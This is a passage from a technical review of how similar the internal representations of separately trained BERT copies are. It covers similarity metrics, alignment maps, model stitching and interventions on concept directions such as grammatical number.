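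Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, judged similarity scores by two criteria borrowed from statistics. A score should be sensitive, meaning that it responds to changes that affect what a model can do, and specific, meaning that it doesn't respond to other changes.

To test specificity, they compared every layer of one BERT-base with every layer of another pretrained with a different seed, and averaged over five pairs. By PWCCA, layer 7 was further from layer 7 of the other copy than from any other layer of its own copy. By CKA, the two layer 7s were closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10 of the same copy. Procrustes distance was in between, and could distinguish layers four or five apart.

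To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, until the damaged states were further from the originals than two copies with different seeds typically are from each other. They also trained a probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% with nothing deleted, and guessing would give 50%.

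| Score | Components deleted before the score registers it | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Measured by CKA, a BERT layer reduced to about 23 of its 768 components is no further from the original than the same layer in another copy of BERT. A concept direction could easily lie among the 745 or so components that were removed.

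The specificity test assumes that models that differ only in their seed are essentially alike, which is what we are trying to find out. If seeds do change what a model represents, PWCCA's large distances may be partly right. Ding and colleagues therefore added a test that doesn't rely on this assumption. They measured each model's distance from the best-performing one and checked whether models that were further away also differed more in accuracy.

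The study used three groups of models: ten BERT-base copies with different pretraining seeds; 100 versions of the original BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI with different seeds; and 100 smaller, eight-layer BERTs, also fine-tuned on MNLI, one for each pairing of ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The table gives the rank correlations between distance and difference in accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

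| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed and layer | Probe for question answering (QNLI) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Pretraining seed and deleted components | Probe for sentiment (SST-2) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS items with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds | Antonym test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds | Numerical reasoning test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

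The high correlations come from sets that include drastic changes, such as that from an early layer to a late one. The last two rows come closest to comparing copies at the same layer, and the scores predict very little there. Ding and colleagues suggest that this is partly because accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, where it ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Another possible reason is that accuracy is a crude measure of behaviour, since two models can be right equally often but on different items.

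The layer also matters. For the models that differed only in fine-tuning seed, CKA's correlation with HANS accuracy was 0.66 at layer 7 but 0.19 at layer 12, where PWCCA's was still 0.57.

### ReSi and the fine-tuned MultiBERTs

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built a larger benchmark, *ReSi*, which compares the models' individual predictions as well as their accuracy. They ran six tests of 24 similarity measures on graph, language and vision models. For BERT, they used the 25 MultiBERTs, fine-tuned on SST-2 or MNLI. They started from different pretrained copies because changing only the fine-tuning seed has little effect on BERT. They compared last-layer states, using either the CLS token or the average over all tokens, in every test except the one of layer order.

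Two of the tests use ten models that differ only in their seeds. They ask whether less similar pairs also differ more in accuracy, or in the probabilities they assign to the answers. Three tests use groups of five models with the same training data, and ask whether models from the same group come out as more alike than models from different groups:

- In the random-label test, the groups had 0%, 75% or 100% of their training labels randomised.
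- In the shortcut test, an extra token at the start of each sentence revealed the correct label, with a reliability that differed between groups.
- In the augmentation test, one group trained on normal sentences and another on sentences with swapped, deleted or replaced words.

The sixth test asks whether layers that are closer together within a model get higher similarity.

These are the results for BERT on SST-2, using the CLS token. Scores on the group tests are areas under the precision–recall curve, where 1 means perfect separation. A measure that ranked pairs at random would score about 0.29 on the random-label and shortcut tests and 0.44 on the augmentation test, because those are the shares of pairs that come from the same group. The other columns are rank correlations, and a negative value means the measure tends to get the order wrong.

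| Measure | Accuracy | Predictions | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| SVCCA | −0.08 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Linear CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |

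The last measure is the overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model and its ten nearest neighbours in the other. It is not one of the six scores defined above.

CKA's correlation rises from about zero to 0.48 when the comparison uses individual predictions instead of accuracy, so it does capture some of the difference in how two fine-tuned copies behave. CKA ranked first across all the language models and tests, and Klabunde and colleagues recommend it or a related measure called distance correlation for language models. But CKA ranked eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, and no measure did well on everything.

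The shortcut test comes closest to testing a single concept, because the models differ in how much they rely on one added token. CKA scores 0.38 on this test, not far above the 0.29 expected by chance, while neighbour overlap scores 0.64. But none of the tests adds or removes a known direction, so the benchmark can't show how small a change each measure can detect.

Even a preprocessing step such as rescaling can change the outcome. In ReSi, the Procrustes distance scores 0.49 on the random-label test when the two sets of states are scaled to the same size, and 0.86 when they aren't. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proposes a measure related to CKA that also keeps the scale, and finds it more accurate than CKA for comparing brain recordings when there are few samples.

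### Scores that are too high by chance

CKA can be well above zero for unrelated data. If two sets of states are independent Gaussian noise with d dimensions and n samples, their expected CKA is about d/(n + d). For 768 dimensions and 1,024 samples, this is 0.43. Real hidden states vary mostly in fewer directions, so the baseline for BERT should be lower, but not zero.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the baseline by shuffling. They randomly re-pair the inputs of the two models, recompute the score and repeat this many times. If τ is the value that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

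(score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. With a τ of 0.4, a raw score of 0.7 becomes 0.5.

Searching for the best-matching layers also inflates similarity scores. Two BERT-base copies have 144 pairs of layers, so the highest score will be high partly by luck. Applying each shuffle to all layers at once and recording the highest shuffled score corrects for this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this procedure, with 500 shuffles per pair of models.

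A prominent earlier finding was that vision and language models become more alike as they become more capable. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration weakened this trend for some similarity measures. The correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but it stayed near 0.85 for a measure of shared nearest neighbours.

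MultiBERTs copies all have the same width and depth, so this bias can't make one pair of copies score higher than another on the same inputs, but it can still inflate every pair's score. The shuffling also assumes that samples are interchangeable. Tokens from the same sentence are not, so for text the shuffle would have to preserve that grouping.

### Scores that are too low

A low score can also mislead. Suppose copy B had kept grammatical number on its small direction but lost the noun–verb distinction on its large one, so that YᵀX was diag(0, 1). CKA would be 1/101, or about 0.01, and the squared Procrustes distance would be 20 out of 22, but a probe for grammatical number would still transfer perfectly from one copy to the other.

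Irrelevant variation has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows analytically that if strong random noise is added to one of two identical sets of states, their CKA score falls to at most the order of √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the clean states and P is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is about 0.1.

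Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron to represent several. Two copies of a network could then have the same features but mix them differently across their neurons. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) tests this with scores based on matching neurons between networks or predicting one network's neuron activations from another's. In toy models, replacing the neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder typically raised the scores, and linear regression scores rose similarly in vision networks.

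### What a score implies about one direction

If the Procrustes distance is 0 or linear CKA is 1, one copy's states on the tested inputs are a rotation of the other's, apart from uniform scaling, so every concept direction has an aligned match. If mean CCA is 1, every direction still has a match, but the map between the copies can be any general linear map. A perfect SVCCA score guarantees this only for the components kept after the cut-off, and a perfect RSA score guarantees only that the distances between states have the same order in both copies.

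For imperfect scores, the Procrustes distance gives a simple guarantee. The squared distance d² is a sum of squared errors over perpendicular directions, so the error along any one direction u can't exceed d². If the first copy's aligned states had no correlation with the second copy's along u, the error there would be at least ||Yu||², the second copy's variation along u. Therefore, if

||Yu||² > d²,

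the copies must share at least some of what varies along u. In the four-word example, d² is 2. The noun–verb direction has a variation of 10, so it passes, but the grammatical-number direction has only 1, so the score guarantees nothing about it.

This condition is hard to meet in BERT. If both copies are scaled to a total variation of 1 and d² is 0.1, a very good fit, the guarantee covers only directions that hold more than 10% of the variance. An average direction in 768 dimensions holds 0.13%. Readout directions are especially likely to hold too little variance, because they tend to avoid high-variance dimensions.

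A high score is evidence that two copies share their main axes of variation, but it is weak evidence about a concept that accounts for a small share of the variance. A low score means that the copies differ substantially somewhere, though the concept may be unaffected, so its direction needs to be tested separately whether the score is high or low.

One such test is to carry the direction across with an alignment map and try it on held-out text. Another adapts Harvey and colleagues' framework by replacing the random targets with the concept's real labels. We fit a readout for the concept in each copy and compare their outputs on the same tokens. In the four-word example, the outputs for noun versus verb agree exactly, but for grammatical number, copy B's readout gives zero for every word. This test needs no alignment map, but it can show only that both copies contain the concept in a linearly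 readable form, not that either copy uses it.

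## How well the MultiBERTs map onto one another, layer by layer

*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2023) fitted flexible, invertible alignment maps between all 25 MultiBERTs. It found that the models match closely in the first six layers and less well in the last six, and that fine-tuning widens the differences in the later layers. It also found that linear maps did much worse. The result for linear maps matters most for concept directions, but it is also the least certain.

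### The Bijection Hypothesis

Ren and colleagues call two models perfectly similar if a diffeomorphism connects their hidden states. A diffeomorphism is a smooth map with a smooth inverse, so it can bend and stretch the space but can't tear it or merge two points. Their Bijection Hypothesis is that such a map links the hidden states of different models. They allowed nonlinear maps because BERT's layers contain a nonlinear function, so the correspondence between two copies might be nonlinear too.

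The claim that such a map exists is weak, because in two or more dimensions some diffeomorphism carries any finite set of distinct points exactly onto any other set of the same size. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models give different texts different hidden states, both before and after training. If this also holds for BERT, a perfect map exists for any finite sample of sentences, even between two untrained copies. The hypothesis is therefore informative only if a map fitted to some sentences also works on others.

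### One coupling layer, step by step

The map is a neural network called BERT-INN (INN stands for "invertible neural network"). It is a stack of affine coupling layers, a design that Ren and colleagues adapted from an earlier network, RealNVP. Each layer receives a vector e of 768 numbers and does the following:

1. It splits e into the first k numbers and the rest.
2. It passes the first k numbers on unchanged.
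3. It feeds those k numbers into two functions, s and t, which each produce one output for every remaining number.
4. It multiplies each remaining number by the exponential of the matching output of s, then adds the matching output of t.

In symbols, if a is the first part of e and b is the rest, then

a′ = a and b′ = b ⊙ exp(s(a)) + t(a),

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. To undo the layer, we compute s(a) and t(a) again from the unchanged part, subtract t(a) from b′ and divide by exp(s(a)), which is never zero. So s and t can be as complicated as we like without having to be invertible themselves. Successive layers must hold different numbers fixed, or the first k would never change. Training minimises the distance between the stack's output and the second copy's state for the same sentence.

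The four words from the two-number example show what one layer can do to a concept direction. Let k be 1, let exp(s) always be 2, and let t(a) be (a − 4)²:

| Word | Before the layer | After the layer |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1) | (1, 11) |
| car | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| dogs | (3, 3) | (3, 7) |
| cars | (7, 3) | (7, 15) |

Before the layer, adding (2, 2) makes either singular word plural. Afterwards, the vector that makes "dog" plural is (2, −4), while the one for "car" is (2, 12), and the two point in nearly opposite directions. "Dogs" now lies exactly halfway between "dog" and "car", so no linear probe can classify those two as singular and "dogs" as plural. The layer lost no information, but there is no longer a single direction for grammatical number. Even a perfect invertible map between two copies would therefore not show that their concept directions match.

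### How closely the maps fit

To compare methods, Ren and colleagues picked eight pairs of MultiBERTs at random. They used samples of 1,600 from MNLI, SST-2 and MRPC, a set of sentence pairs labelled as paraphrases or not. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each text (mean pooling). They then fitted each map on training texts and measured the distance that remained after mapping on test texts. Three of the alternative maps come from CCA and its variants, SVCCA and PWCCA.

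| Map | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.150 |
| SVCCA | 0.118 | 0.200 | 0.085 |
| Linear regression | 0.102 | 0.090 | 0.064 |
| PWCCA | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| BERT-INN | 0.046 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Non-invertible network | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.026 |

BERT-INN has the smallest distance of the invertible maps, but it beats PWCCA on MNLI by only 0.007, and both averages have a reported spread of more than 0.03. The SVCCA distances aren't directly comparable with the others, because Ren and colleagues measured them after reducing the number of dimensions.

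Linear regression appears to do worse than the best possible linear map. Least-squares regression should have the lowest squared error of any linear map on the data used to fit it, but PWCCA, which is also linear, has a lower training distance on MNLI (0.055 against 0.100) and MRPC (0.042 against 0.062). Either the regression did not reach its optimum, or the two methods' distances are on different scales.

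The sample is also small for a general linear map. Each output coordinate of a 768 × 768 map depends on 768 weights, so 1,600 texts provide about two per weight. Under textbook assumptions, the test distance of an ordinary least-squares fit would be nearly twice the training distance. The reported distances are almost equal (0.102 and 0.100 on MNLI), which is another sign that something other than ordinary least squares produced them. A Procrustes rotation has about half as many free parameters and would have been a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

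In a separate test, Ren and colleagues transformed real BERT states with a randomly initialised invertible network and measured how closely each method could recover the transformation. BERT-INN came within 0.006, and the best linear method came within 0.14. BERT-INN can therefore recover a nonlinear map when one exists, but the test favours it by design and doesn't show whether real copies of BERT differ in this way.

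Mean pooling limits what any of these maps can show about words. In the two-number example, "dog" and "cars" have the average state (4, 2), and so do "dogs" and "car", so the average doesn't show which word is plural. Real hidden states also reflect their context, so the differences wouldn't cancel exactly, but the average still blurs concepts that belong to single tokens. If a linear map fits every token, it also fits the averages. This doesn't hold for curved maps in general, so we can't use a curved map fitted to averages to carry a token-level direction from one copy to another.

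### Injecting one copy's last layer into another

A small distance doesn't guarantee that a map preserves what the second model uses. Ren and colleagues tested this with layer injection, a form of model stitching, which joins parts of different networks. They took two copies fine-tuned on the same task and mapped the first copy's last layer onto the second's. They then put the mapped states into the second copy and let its classifier answer with unchanged weights. The accuracies, in percent, were:

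| Map | MNLI | SST-2 | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-INN | 75.75 ± 8.97 | 74.01 ± 15.61 | 86.34 ± 1.07 |
| Non-invertible network | 29.61 ± 15.37 | 64.25 ± 19.78 | 53.58 ± 25.76 |
| Linear regression | 37.15 ± 24.26 | 54.14 ± 31.27 | 45.93 ± 28.48 |
| PWCCA | 39.70 ± 4.57 | 50.24 ± 0.90 | 50.00 ± 18.38 |
| CCA | 30.37 ± 9.30 | 45.46 ± 12.36 | 51.72 ± 18.60 |
| Random labels | 33.55 ± 0.43 | 50.44 ± 1.20 | 52.90 ± 2.51 |

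BERT-INN transfers much of the information the classifier uses, but a fine-tuned BERT-base normally scores about 84% on MNLI and above 90% on SST-2, so the map loses a good deal on both.

The non-invertible network had the smallest distances in the earlier comparison but did far worse than BERT-INN here. Ren and colleagues suggest it distorts features the rest of the model needs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that stitching by matching hidden states directly can be too strict, because it ignores which directions the later layers use, while matching only the outputs can be too loose.

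If the classifier is linear, the near-chance results can't be a limit of linear maps. Let C_A and C_B be the weight matrices of the two copies' classifiers, with one column per answer, and let C_B⁺ be the pseudoinverse of C_B. If the columns of C_B are linearly independent, C_B⁺C_B is the identity matrix. Now map each state x from copy A to xW, where W = C_A C_B⁺. Leaving aside constant offsets, copy B's classifier gives it the scores

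xW C_B = x C_A C_B⁺ C_B = x C_A,

which are copy A's own scores. So there is a linear map that makes copy B answer exactly as copy A does. The failure of linear regression therefore points to a problem with how the map was fitted or applied.

The large spreads fit this explanation. SST-2 has two almost equally common answers, so a classifier that has lost all information about sentiment should score close to 50% every time. If ±31 is a standard deviation, some pairs scored far above 50% and others far below. A score far below 50% means the information was transferred but the answers came out reversed.

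On MNLI, the map W passes this test even though it preserves only the three scores that determine the answer. It discards everything else in the hidden state, including any concept direction that doesn't affect those scores.

BERT-INN's success raises a different concern, because very flexible maps can succeed even when there is little real correspondence to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) used invertible maps to match a network's hidden states to the variables of a simple algorithm. They tested each match by swapping those variables between inputs and checking whether the output changed as expected under the algorithm. With nonlinear maps, it did so 100% of the time on a task of identifying which person in a sentence receives something, even though the language models had random, untrained weights. This result doesn't refute Ren and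 colleagues, because it concerns matching a network to an algorithm rather than to another network. But it means BERT-INN needs a control in which one of the two copies is untrained.

### The layer profile before and after fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues then used BERT-INN to align all 25 copies at every layer on MNLI. The distance was close to 0.02 in layers 1 to 6, then rose from 0.03 to over 0.06 between layers 7 and 12. They suggest that early layers learn low-level features common to many texts, while later layers learn more complex features that allow several reasonable solutions.

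After fine-tuning, layers 1 to 6 remained similar across copies, but the distance in the later layers reached 0.12, twice the maximum before fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning probably leads the copies to different solutions. They also compared attention weights, which govern how tokens exchange information, and found distances of only 0.0002 to 0.0004 both before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that attention varies far less between copies than hidden states do.

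All of these comparisons depend on the scale of the numbers being compared. If every number in a layer's hidden states doubled, the distance between copies would double, even though the copies agreed as well as before. Fine-tuning may push texts with different labels further apart in the last layers, which would increase the distance for the same reason. The comparison with attention is even less reliable, because the study describes attention weights both as interactions between hidden states and as weight matrices, and numbers of either kind are typically much smaller than those in a hidden state. A fairer measure would divide each distance by how much the target states vary.

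*Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (2019) used CKA, a similarity measure that ignores overall scale, to compare eight-layer BERTs trained on different languages. It compared their mean-pooled representations of translations of the same sentences and found the highest similarity in the first few layers. This agrees with the direction of Ren and colleagues' result but can't confirm that the differences triple.

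There is also some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes models less similar. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) used CKA to compare two fine-tuning runs of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, and found that their CLS states were similar in the later layers. But restarting only the fine-tuning is a much smaller change than restarting pretraining, so both results could be right.

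### Evidence for simpler maps

Studies of other models suggest that a rotation, or a map close to one, can do much better than Ren and colleagues' linear results imply. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023), Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues ran a similar stitching test on pretrained text encoders, including RoBERTa, ELECTRA, ALBERT and two versions of BERT. They trained a linear classifier on one encoder's states, then tested it on states mapped from another. The accuracies below are averages over pairs of encoders.

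| Task | Original encoder | No map | General linear map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (type of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| AG News (topic) | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| DBpedia (topic) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| IMDB (film review sentiment) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

These encoders differ in much more than their seeds, yet a rotation kept 85–97% of the original accuracy. Maiorca and colleagues first rescaled each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1, so the full map wasn't a pure rotation of the raw states.

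The general linear map did worse than the rotation, even though every rotation is also a linear map. It probably overfit, because the number of texts used to fit the maps was comparable to the number of dimensions. When Maiorca and colleagues instead scaled each state to length 1, the linear map's accuracy on TREC fell to 0.44, while the rotation still scored 0.77. Ren and colleagues' regression may have had a similar problem.

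More recent work on linear maps has concentrated on newer models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) trained linear classifiers on one model's embeddings and found that they preserved their performance on linearly mapped embeddings from another, using models from OpenAI, Cohere, Google and others. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) compared two seeds of Pythia-160M, which is closer to a comparison of MultiBERTs copies. The average error, as a fraction of the diameter of the space that the states occupy, was 0.219 for the best reordering, 0.150 for a rotation with uniform scaling and 0.131 for a general linear map. Rotation with uniform scaling therefore brought most of the improvement over reordering, as McCann's results on Pythia-70m would suggest.

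The best evidence of a linear correspondence between the MultiBERTs comes from their weights. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) multiplies weight vectors by their own copy's token embedding matrix, which gives each vector one score per vocabulary item. The scores are comparable across copies because all copies have the same vocabulary. When two MultiBERTs copies were compared this way, weights from a given layer in one tended to match weights from the same layer in the other. Without the multiplication, the matches looked random.

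The same idea gives a linear map for hidden states, E_A E_B⁺, where E_A and E_B are the embedding matrices. This map requires no fitting to example texts. The study tried it only on GPT-2 models. The stitched model classified film reviews with about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 runs, and did not do significantly better than chance in the other 8. Linear structure therefore seems to be present in the MultiBERTs, but this shortcut is too unreliable to transfer a concept direction between models.

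Theory gives a partial reason to expect linear maps. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that, for a broad family of models, the representations of two models trained on the same data become equal up to a linear map in the limit. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) includes BERT in this family, but also shows that two models with nearly equal outputs can have very different representations, related by a nonlinear map. Real copies of BERT have similar but not identical outputs, so their representations could differ in this way. The 2020 theorem also applies only to the vector that the output layer multiplies by its vocabulary weights, which BERT computes from the layer 12 hidden state through another nonlinear step.

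For earlier layers, Nelson and colleagues prove that two copies with the same outputs differ by a rotation plus an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model, and L measures how much the remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances. If those layers barely change distances, L is close to 0 and the two copies' hidden states must have almost the same shape. But L is hard to measure in practice, so the theorem doesn't tell us how close to a rotation the map between two BERT copies should be.

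### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would fit three increasingly flexible maps between the same pairs of MultiBERTs at each layer: a rotation with uniform scaling, a linear map with a penalty on large weights, and an invertible network that starts from the linear solution. The test should use hidden states from at least 100,000 individual tokens, with separate documents for fitting and testing. Dividing the test error by the variation in the target states would make the errors comparable across layers.

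Layer injection should cover every layer and measure how well the second copy predicts masked words. This is a much harder test than three-way classification, because the mapped states must preserve enough information to choose among 30,000 tokens. Repeating the procedure with an untrained copy as the source would show how much a flexible map can achieve by itself. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) suggests two more safeguards. It transfers steering vectors between models with a rotation fitted to one set of concepts, tests them on concepts left out of the fitting, and includes a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs as a control.

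If the rotation did as well as the invertible network on new text, there would be little reason to think the copies differ by more than a rotation. A direction, such as the one for grammatical number, could then be rotated into the second copy and compared with the direction fitted there. If the general linear map did better than the rotation and as well as the network, directions could still match, but probe weights and mean differences would have to be transformed by different rules. If the network did clearly better than both, each concept would need its own test. For grammatical number, the test would be whether going from "dog" to "dogs" is still the same shift as going from "car" to "cars" in the second copy.

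## Subject number and other grammatical features refitted in each copy

Fitting a concept direction separately in each copy requires no alignment map. Hao and Linzen did this for grammatical number. They found a few directions in the original BERT that control whether it predicts "is" or "are", and got similar results on the 25 MultiBERTs. This shows that the copies encode number in a similar way, but not that their directions correspond. The main study to measure angles between probes from different seeds found them nearly perpendicular, but it compared raw coordinates without an alignment map.

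### Iterative nullspace projection

One probe often misses some of what a linear classifier could use. If we subtract the average from the four words in the two-number example, their states become:

| Word | Centred state | After removing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| car | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| dogs | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| cars | (3, 1) | (3, 0) |

The probe's direction is (0, 1). Removing that direction stops the probe from working, but a new probe that labels a word plural when its first number exceeds 2 still classifies three of the four words correctly.

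Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, deal with this by repeating the removal. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept and scale its weight vector to length 1. Call this b₁.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along b₁. The states now lie in the probe's nullspace, where its weights give every state a score of zero.
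3. Train a new probe on these states to get b₂, then remove that direction too.
4. Continue for a chosen number of rounds, or until a new probe does no better than guessing.

Each new direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones, because the states no longer vary along them. INLP removes only the information that a linear classifier can use. In a test on the gender associations of word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

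The number of INLP rounds doesn't measure how many dimensions a concept occupies. In the example, removing the mean difference, (2, 2), would make the singular and plural averages equal in one step. By the *LEACE* theorem, a linear classifier could then no longer distinguish singular from plural. INLP needs a second round here only because it removes the probe's direction rather than the mean difference.

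### Reversing the number of the subject

Hao and Linzen ran INLP on 4,000 hidden states at a time, half from singular subjects and half from plural ones. The sentences had a relative clause between the subject and the main verb, as in "The author that the teacher admires is happy". They then changed the states in BERT and ran the later layers on the changed states.

The coordinate of a state h along bⱼ is λⱼ = h·bⱼ. With k directions, the changed state is

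h̃ = h − α(λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ).

Because the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, this turns each λⱼ into (1 − α)λⱼ. If α is 1, every state has coordinate 0 along these directions, so they no longer separate singular from plural. If α is 2, λⱼ becomes −λⱼ. If α is 5, it becomes −4λⱼ, which is on the opposite side of zero and four times as far from it.

Reversal works only if singular and plural states lie on opposite sides of zero. Before centring, the second number in the example was 1 for singular words and 3 for plural ones. An α of 2 would turn these into −1 and −3, which are both on the singular side of the boundary at 2. Erasure with α = 1 doesn't require this, since it gives all the words the same value.

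To measure the effect, Hao and Linzen masked the main verb and checked whether BERT gave "is" or "are" the higher probability. Accuracy near 50% would suggest that the change had erased the subject's number, and accuracy near zero would suggest that the change had reversed it. They tried α values of 2, 3 and 5 with two, four or eight directions, and the effect grew as either α or the number of directions increased. With α = 5 and eight directions, changing every position at layer 8 lowered BERT's accuracy from 91.7% to 15.4%.

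This effect is much larger than the one in the earlier study that supplied their sentences. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) used eight INLP directions for whether a word is inside a relative clause. Changing the masked verb's state to indicate that it was inside the clause raised the probability of the wrong verb form by at most 14 percentage points. Probes could detect the clause boundary at every layer, but changing this information had the expected effect only in the middle layers, so a direction that a probe can detect isn't necessarily one that the model uses.

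Hao and Linzen conclude that a linear encoding determines BERT's choice of verb form. Their result is strong evidence that the later layers respond to these directions, but weaker evidence about how much BERT relies on them in ordinary sentences, because an α of 5 creates states much more extreme than BERT normally produces.

### Number moves from the subject to the verb

The effect depends on which positions are changed. At layer 8, changing only the subject's state reduced accuracy to 57.5%, so other positions must also carry the subject's number by that layer.

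An embedded verb can also show the subject's number before the main verb does. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", "admires" shows that the author is singular, as does "author" itself. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" does. In sentences like the second, changing the subject alone at any layer up to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. In sentences like the first, changing the subject had no effect, even when the embedded verb was changed too. BERT had apparently spread the information to other positions as well.

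In layers 10 to 12, directions fitted at the subject had no effect anywhere. When Hao and Linzen fitted them at the main verb instead, accuracy at layer 12 fell to 7.6%. If a comparison between copies mixed the two positions, a difference between subjects and verbs could look like a difference between seeds.

### Do the directions carry only number?

Hao and Linzen also changed the states of words other than nouns and verbs, and measured BERT's perplexity on those words. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Changing the states along the number directions had no effect on perplexity, while changing them along eight random dimensions multiplied it by 52.8 on average.

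This suggests that the number directions carry little other information that BERT uses for these words. But the formula moves a state in proportion to its coordinates, so the changes along the number directions and the random dimensions may have differed greatly in size. Probes tend not to use directions in which states vary a lot, whereas random dimensions can include part of BERT's large outlier coordinates. A stricter control would use random dimensions along which the states move as far as they do along the number directions.

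### The repetition on the MultiBERTs

Hao and Linzen repeated the layer-by-layer experiment on the 25 MultiBERTs, fitting new directions in each copy, and obtained similar results. The similarity extends beyond the presence of number information, because the same procedure also disrupts verb agreement in the copies, with a similar pattern across layers.

They report curves for the whole collection and give no figures for individual copies. The error bands come from five samples of training data for the probes, so they don't show the spread between seeds. An unusual copy could easily go unnoticed, because if 24 copies fell to 15% correct at layer 8 and one stayed at 92%, the average would be 18%.

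Hao and Linzen also did not compare the directions from different copies, with or without an alignment map. Two copies could both pass the test even if one used nearly the same direction for noun number and verb number while the other used perpendicular directions. All the test sentences follow the same template, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of text.

### Angles between probe subspaces

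Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, compared probes from different seeds. They trained linear probes for nine tasks on 290 snapshots from five MultiBERTs seeds, including the EarlyBERTs. The tasks ranged from parts of speech and syntactic dependencies to sentiment and question answering. Each probe learned how much weight to give each layer, then applied one weight vector per class to the combined state.

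A task with c classes therefore gives up to c directions, which together span a subspace. To compare two subspaces, let the columns of Q_A and Q_B be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. If the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the principal angles are

θᵢ = arccos(σᵢ).

The principal angle between two single directions is the ordinary angle between them, ignoring sign. For larger subspaces, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those already chosen. For example, the floor and a wall of a room share a line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90°.

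Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found these typical angles:

| Probes for the same task, trained on | Angle |
|---|---|
| Successive snapshots, steps 1,000 to 10,000 | about 45° |
| Successive snapshots near the end of training | 5–20° |
| Two runs with the same initial weights but slightly different text | about 60° |
| Different MultiBERTs seeds at the same step | over 80° |

They infer that a task's subspace is more sensitive to the initial weights than to small differences in the training text. The angles between subspaces support this in raw coordinates. But runs with the same initial weights start with their coordinates in the same order, and the lack of a shared order between seeds is enough to produce large angles. The result therefore shows that the subspaces don't match across seeds in raw coordinates, but they might still match once the coordinates are aligned.

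The angles between seeds are also close to chance. For two random p-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average p/d. With 768 dimensions, this gives about 87° for a two-class task such as sentiment and 75° for the 51 part-of-speech tags. Chance angles are larger in wider models. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports an average of 88.7° for random subspaces of a few dimensions in a space of about 4,000.

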